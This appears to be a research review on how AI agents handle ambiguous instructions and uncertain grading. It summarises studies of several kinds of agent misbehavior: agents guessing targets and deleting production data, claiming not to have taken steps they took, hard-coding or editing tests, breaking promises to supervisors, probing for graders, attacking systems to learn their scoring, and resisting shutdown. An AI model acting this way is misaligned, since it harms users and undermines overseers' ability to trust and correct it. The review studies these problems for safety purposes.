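The harness strongly affected how often agents asked questions. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6 percent of runs with the NullClaw harness, but in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model asked in 47.3 percent of runs with NullClaw and 3.0 percent with OpenClaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often with OpenClaw than with NullClaw, in 19.4 percent of runs compared with 10.5 percent. We therefore can't treat how often an agent asks as a direct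 measure of how uncertain the model is.

### Guessing the target

Guesses are more dangerous when an agent controls live computer systems. In 2026, an agent that was reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on the company. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and presents UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release.

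Each job had 32 versions of its instruction, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether they placed the work on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread and be impossible to undo. The files, services and correct action stayed the same. The agents could run commands without asking for permission, and a program compared the system before and after each run. An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object or used a broader or more destructive operation than the job required.

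Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. In runs where the agent acted, it crossed at least one boundary 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the time, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract omits this condition. Across all runs, including those in which the agent changed nothing, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. These averages cover both precise and deliberately vague instructions, while the table compares the two extremes of each feature.

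| Instruction | Agent acted | Correct and within scope, when it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Action fully stated | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| Action least clear | 58.5% | 29.4% |
| Target uniquely named | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| Target least certain | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% |
| Shared system | 64.0% | 43.0% |

The least certain targets had descriptions such as "the old one", which fitted several objects. The agents usually chose a plausible object and went ahead, and they got the job right less than a tenth of the time. At that success rate, asking is better than guessing unless a reply is very unlikely or asking is almost as bad as making a mistake.

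The agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but their response to an unclear action was less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, asked in 30.2 percent of runs when the instruction fully stated the action. The rate rose to 63.1 percent at the third of four levels of vagueness, then fell to 49.6 percent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target leads naturally to a question, because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. A very vague request gives it nothing so specific to ask about.

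How often agents asked also varied widely across combinations of model and harness. DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7 percent of runs, while Haiku asked in about 40 percent. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs with OpenAI's harness but 10.5 percent with another. Ji and colleagues conjecture that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

### The size of the possible damage

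An agent has more reason to ask, or to do nothing if nobody will reply, when a wrong guess could cause a larger loss. In UnderSpecBench, however, agents acted almost as often on a shared system as on a contained one, and outright refusals rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 percent of runs. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 47.1 percent of runs, up from 42.0 percent. A low chance of a reply might explain why agents didn't ask more, but it can't explain why they acted almost as often when a mistake would spread.

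The test may understate how much potential damage affects agents' behavior. Only the wording of the instruction changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files and services in both cases. The wording also had only two levels, compared with four for the action and the target.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, found a similar result with a different method. They built 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or question the other, for example because a detail is missing, two requirements conflict or a necessary tool fails. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right.

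Among tasks where agents should have held back, they did so in 58.5 percent of those that called for a change, such as sending an email, and 61.8 percent of those that called only for a report. The risk of changing something therefore did not make them more careful. This comparison is less controlled than UnderSpecBench because the two groups contain different tasks, but it covers many more models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

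Some agents recognized the problem only after they had taken an irreversible step. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the conditions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. If they had checked the conditions first, the user would still have had a seat. In 2.6 percent of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the critical step and then claimed they had not.

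In 74 percent of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the problem, so more information would not have prevented these failures. Liu and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models became better at recognizing when not to act from one generation to the next, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became worse at this even as they became better at completing tasks.

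### When asking looks expensive

The tests so far measured agents' questions but not the value of real replies. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing benchmarks, removed one or two pieces of information from each, and let agents attempt the altered tasks with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was a language model with access to the original task, and it answered only questions about the missing information.

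Users' replies often helped. On a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing, it solved 47 percent of tasks if it could not ask a user and 78 percent if it could. Models differed greatly in how often they asked, and their rates also depended on the kind of task. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs on the tool-use tasks and 81 percent on code repairs. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50 percent of runs on the tool-use tasks and never on code repairs.

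Pu and colleagues tested how agents respond to the downside of asking questions by varying how the instructions described the user. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 attempts at tool-use tasks with each description. Without a user to ask, the agent completed an average of 39.3 percent of each task, measured by checkpoints passed.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in average progress |
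|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy with important work | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked a very busy user less than half as many questions as a waiting user, and it seems to have dropped the less useful ones. The 124 questions to the busy user added about 0.13 points each, while the 142 additional questions to the waiting user added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each. The agent also asked more when the missing information was more important. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when the information was essential and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when it could infer the information and the user was busy.

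This fits the theory well, but the descriptions also contained orders. The description of the waiting user included an instruction not to guess, and the description of the busy user included an instruction to interrupt only if the agent would otherwise get something factually wrong. The agent may have been following these orders rather than weighing the user's time for itself. The researchers also tried the different descriptions with only one model.

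Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague phrases can be harder for agents to handle than missing ones. When an instruction mentioned "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but when it named no file, they might notice that something was missing. Huang and colleagues found the same difference. Their agents asked in 31.8 percent of runs with a missing goal but only 13.2 percent with an ambiguous one. A vague phrase may let an agent settle on one reading without considering others.

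### How training can discourage "I don't know"

Ji and colleagues suspect that agents guess so readily because their training rewards finished work. An earlier experiment shows how this can happen. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

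The researchers then gave the models unanswerable questions. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the model has to find it from the average of the rest. The original problem states where the list starts, but the altered version does not, so many answers are possible.

Training on answerable problems alone made the models much less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer, and refusal rates fell by more than 80 percent in some cases. On a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30 to 8 percent.

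The reward rule explains why. A model gets 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 point for "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, and 0 otherwise. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and s the chance that the model would solve it if it were answerable. Answering then earns (1 − u)s on average, and "I don't know" earns u, so the model should refuse when

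u > (1 − u)s

If every training problem is answerable, u is always zero, so "I don't know" never earns a point and any guess with a chance of being right does better.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions. The table gives refusal rates on unanswerable questions after training without these problems and after training with them. The training included nothing like the factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

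| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

A model benefits from this change only if it learns which problems are unanswerable. If it couldn't tell them from answerable ones, u would be 0.1 for every problem. With s at 0.5, answering everything would then earn 0.45 points per problem, and refusing everything would earn 0.1. The three larger models did learn the difference. Their accuracy on answerable mathematics problems usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, but by as much as 8 on one small competition.

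The high refusal rates on factual questions are harder to interpret. The researchers tested answerable problems only in mathematics and science, so the refusals could partly reflect a general tendency to refuse unfamiliar kinds of question.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed on the mathematics problems when 10 percent of its training problems were unanswerable. When 30 percent were, its average refusal rate on unanswerable questions reached about 90 percent and its accuracy on answerable ones barely fell, so it could distinguish many of the unanswerable problems from the answerable ones. At 10 percent, it probably gave the answer "I don't know" to unanswerable problems too rarely to learn that this earned a point.

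These models learned to abstain because "I don't know" earns a point immediately, not because of option value. The answer ends the episode, so the model never gets to make a better choice with more information. It learns to recognize a type of problem and give the rewarded response, much as it might in geometry. The experiment does show that training can remove or restore a cautious response, depending on whether that response is ever rewarded.

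### Training a model to ask

A question has option value only if the model can use the reply. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained models in this situation with a method called CIGAsk. In their main test, a model answers questions about companies' financial tables. Some questions are ambiguous. For example, a question might leave out the year of a figure when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. The model can answer at once or first ask a simulated user who knows which year is correct.

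The reward has three parts. The model earns up to 1 point for the final answer, depending on how closely the words match the correct one. It also earns a reward for each question, based on how much the user's reply helps:

information gain = log P(correct answer | reply) − log P(correct answer | no reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies these probabilities, so the standard doesn't shift as training changes the model. The reward is 0.3 times the gain, within fixed limits. Finally, the model gains 0.3 if it asks about an original question that human annotators marked as ambiguous, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear question, and gets no bonus for answering one directly.

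If b is the probability that a question is ambiguous, the bonus averages 0.6b − 0.3 for asking and −0.3b for answering directly. Based on this part of the reward alone, the model should ask whenever b is above one-third, which includes many questions that are probably clear. The threshold is even lower if the reply is likely to be useful.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The table gives the results for their 7-billion-parameter model.

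| Reward in training | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Average answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| No bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The setup in the last row is closest to ordinary training. The user always replied, and a properly formed request for clarification carried no penalty. The model still asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions, even though it could have used the replies to improve its answers. It probably faced the same circular problem as the agents that never learned to read a sign. Before reinforcement learning, it never asked for clarification in tests, and only 16 percent of its training questions were ambiguous, so it had few chances to learn how useful replies were. However, each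 result comes from a single training run.

Li and colleagues overcame this problem by rewarding the model for asking questions. Its high rate of questions therefore shows that it learned to recognize ambiguity, but not that it learned to calculate option value. The model received the bonus for asking about an ambiguous request even if the reply was useless, and the training never varied the user's time or the damage from a wrong answer.

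The model still answered most general-knowledge questions from outside the training data without asking. On two sets of these questions, it asked in 5.6 and 9.4 percent of cases, and its answers were about as accurate as those of the original model.

### Ambiguity and shutdown

Researchers also disagree about whether ambiguous instructions explain why some language models resisted being shut down in tests. Google DeepMind researchers found that the resistance disappeared once they made the model's priorities explicit, while Palisade Research found that some resistance persisted under clear instructions.

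## Clear instructions with unknown scoring

A developer asks a language model to make a function faster without changing what it returns. The instruction is clear, but the model may be uncertain how its *grader*, the program, model or person that scores the work, will judge the result. The grader might run only the tests in the project folder, or it might also run tests that the model can't see. Asking the developer can resolve uncertainty about an underspecified request, but it may not help here because the developer may have no more information about the scoring than the model has.

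### A second layer of uncertainty

Write i for the job the person wants done and g for the grader. The probability of each grader, given the instruction, is

p(g | instruction) = Σ_i p(i | instruction) p(g | i)

A clear instruction makes p(i | instruction) equal to 1 for one job, but several graders may still be possible for that job. Reward comes from the grader, so an instruction can specify exactly what the user wants and still leave the policy's reward function uncertain.

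In the coding example, the model could take a shortcut, such as hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. The shortcut always passes those tests and always fails the hidden ones. A proper solution is harder to write and passes with probability 0.8, whichever tests the grader runs. The table gives the expected reward if the grader runs hidden tests in 30 percent of episodes.

| Approach | Visible tests only | Hidden tests too | Average |
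|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Proper solution | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Whichever suits the grader | 1 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

A model that can't tell the graders apart should write the proper solution, which is a compromise between them. If it could identify the grader first, it would earn 0.14 more, so it has a reason to look for clues, perhaps by searching the computer for a grading script. It usually has no reason to wait, because nobody announces the scoring rule before the model submits its work.

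### Guessing the grader as a general skill

A trick that fools one grader raises reward only on the tasks that grader scores, but the ability to work out what a grader checks can raise reward on many tasks. Training on all of those tasks may therefore reinforce that ability. Policies that infer a hidden task from clues develop a similar skill, but they often see rewards during the episode. A language model may have to rely instead on the wording of the prompt, surrounding files and what it learned from earlier graders. If proper work scored best with every grader, guessing what the grader checks would bring no advantage.

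There is some evidence that this kind of reasoning grows during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examined checkpoints (saved copies) of the reasoning model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that was used to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. As this stage progressed, the model reasoned more about scoring and oversight that the scenario did not mention. It also considered a wider range of ideas about what would earn reward and searched more often for a grader it assumed was there.

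The increase also occurred in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain all of it. More reasoning about oversight also did not always lead to worse behavior. In a test where the model could falsify its survey answers, the misconduct rate fluctuated but showed no significant net change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that reasoning about feedback may be useful in so many environments that training tends to select for it.

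*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test in which the prompt asks for one kind of number but contains a hint that another kind will score. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in an obscure programming language that the model had to decode by reasoning alone.

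Such tests are hard to interpret because a model may treat an obvious hint as part of the instruction or suspect a trap. Also, a model that pursues reward and one that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

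*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the AI safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite. The other read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and compared how often each used the style.

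Both preferences have to change together, because in early trials that changed only one, models tended to assume that other people shared it. For example, a model that read that graders like a style might use it to please users. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models respond, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, and each copy trained on two sets.

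To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, except for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. This may be partly because the original model already leaned that way.

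They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints saved before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Preferences among the other three changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on longer programming exercises.

In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a coding task. The model needed a restricted tool to complete the task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had read that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

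| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents. The largest change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the late checkpoint more honest than the early one. Its honesty depended much more than the early one's on what it thought the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety records, showed the same pattern.

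Højmark and colleagues also studied models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. These models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python problems, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building a list by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned more from the training than how to edit tests.

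### How far the result reaches

The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't pursue reward or that the documents didn't change its behavior. Training on the documents might have had other effects, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly before and after it.

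Later checkpoints recall the documents more often while they work, which could explain why the gap grew. However, the gap also grew among responses that recalled the preferences correctly. This check is limited because, on the ten additional sets of tasks, it kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses. Differences in how believable the documents were could bias the comparison between graders and users, but they are less likely to explain a change from one checkpoint to the next.

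Stating the preferences in the prompt would take fewer resources, but it did not rank the checkpoints consistently. Both favored the grader, and the late one did not reliably favor it more. GPT-5.5 was particularly sensitive to the wording. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, it favored the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over OpenAI's leadership. After the researchers added one line suggesting that the task had a hidden purpose, it favored users over the grader by 5 points and the leadership over the grader by 9.

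Researchers also disagree about how much of a model's everyday behavior depends on such beliefs. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes the flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that training rewarded. A model with such a reflex might keep exaggerating its success even after it recognizes that the user dislikes this. Its author accepts that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but thinks that many of their bad habits in ordinary use are reflexes. The experiment with two copies is good evidence of flexibility in the tasks it covered, since the copies differed only in their training documents, but it doesn't show how flexible models are in other settings.

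### An experiment on keeping options open

The results concern how models act on beliefs about reward, not whether they keep options open. Each copy learned a definite belief about what the grader preferred, and the study did not vary uncertainty about the reward. Breaking the promise completed the task at once and didn't preserve a choice for later. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect other goals, including its future options, but their measure doesn't distinguish these motives.

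A different experiment could test the link directly. A user asks a model to convert some records to either of two formats and says both are equally good, but the grader gives a point for only one. Some copies of the model learn from documents which format scores, while others learn that the odds are even. The scoring rule appears before the deadline in half of the episodes and never appears in the rest. Conversion either destroys the original records or leaves a backup that lets the model switch formats without penalty. Waiting slightly reduces the reward.

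As in the two-room example, waiting is better when q(1 − p)r > c, where q is the chance that the rule appears, p is the model's confidence in its best guess, r is the loss from having to switch and c is the loss from waiting. The model should delay conversion in only one of the eight combinations of the three conditions, where the odds are even, the rule will appear and conversion destroys the originals. If it delays in all eight, it has a habit of waiting or some other reason for caution. If it converts the records at once in all eight, uncertainty about the grader isn't making it keep options open.

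Researchers could test whether training on many graders produces this behavior by comparing a model trained under many scoring rules with one trained on the same jobs under a single known rule. They would first have to check that the documents had worked by asking each copy which format it expected to score well. Documents may teach even odds between formats less reliably than a definite preference for one.

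### Stating the scoring rule

If developers state the scoring rule, the model no longer has to guess it, which would remove one incentive to investigate the grader. That incentive can be strong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, found that agents that attacked another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how they were scored.

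Showing agents the tests can also help with legitimate work. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build a whole software project from a written description. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the tests, its pass rate rose from 40.2 to 59.4 percent. The benefit was smaller in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), where leaving tests of existing behavior visible raised results by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

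A model that can see the tests can try to pass them without doing the task as instructed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, though models could still write code that recognized particular test cases.

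Hiding a flawed scoring rule from the policy doesn't stop the policy from learning to exploit it if the same rule applies throughout training, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example. The reward added up points from a checklist, so a model could make up for missing the crucial advice by including many easy items. Training raised a small model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria that physicians had written separately fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. A training method that used the checklists to guide the model's attempts produced an equally large fall in the score on the physicians' criteria.

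Better checking would not fully solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model can score higher under a correctly applied checklist while its answers get worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover. Including such a checklist in the prompt could make its gaps easier to exploit, since the model would no longer have to discover them.

### Varying hidden graders

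Developers could instead use several graders and not reveal which one applies. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a similar approach for a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier. If the worker dislikes risk, uncertainty about which task will pay more discourages putting all the effort into the easy one, but it also exposes the worker to more risk. Standard multitask training maximizes average reward, so the trained policy is not averse to risk. Using several graders changes the policy's best behavior only if it changes the average reward for different behaviors, for instance because a shortcut that scores well with one grader fails with another.

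In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30 to 50 percent of the items on a scoring checklist at each training step. This leaves the average training signal almost unchanged, and they show that only its scale differs before a final adjustment. On science questions, a stronger judge gave an eight-billion-parameter model an average of 50.4 percent late in ordinary training and 57.4 percent when about half the items were omitted. On medical questions, the improvement was only from 28.2 to 30.1 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise makes it harder to learn tricks that depend on a single item, but they haven't established this as the cause. Even with the omissions, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training.

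Varied graders can also reward better guessing. In the coding example, the proper solution earns 0.80 if the model has no idea which grader it faces. Now suppose it sees a clue that correctly indicates whether hidden tests will run with probability a. If it takes the shortcut whenever the clue points to visible tests only, it earns

0.7[a + 0.8(1 − a)] + 0.3(0.8a) = 0.56 + 0.38a

This exceeds 0.80 once the clue is right about 63 percent of the time. Variety therefore favors proper work only if the model can't easily tell the graders apart. A comment on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* suggests that complex graders and realistic prompts make guessing harder, so doing what users want becomes the easiest way to score well. This is plausible, but the comment offers no experiment to test it.

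Developers can also combine the two remedies by telling the model what the grader checks but hiding the test cases. If they run hidden tests in every episode and tell the model so, the shortcut earns nothing and the proper solution still earns 0.80. The model then gains nothing by guessing which grader it faces, although it may still gain by finding the hidden tests.
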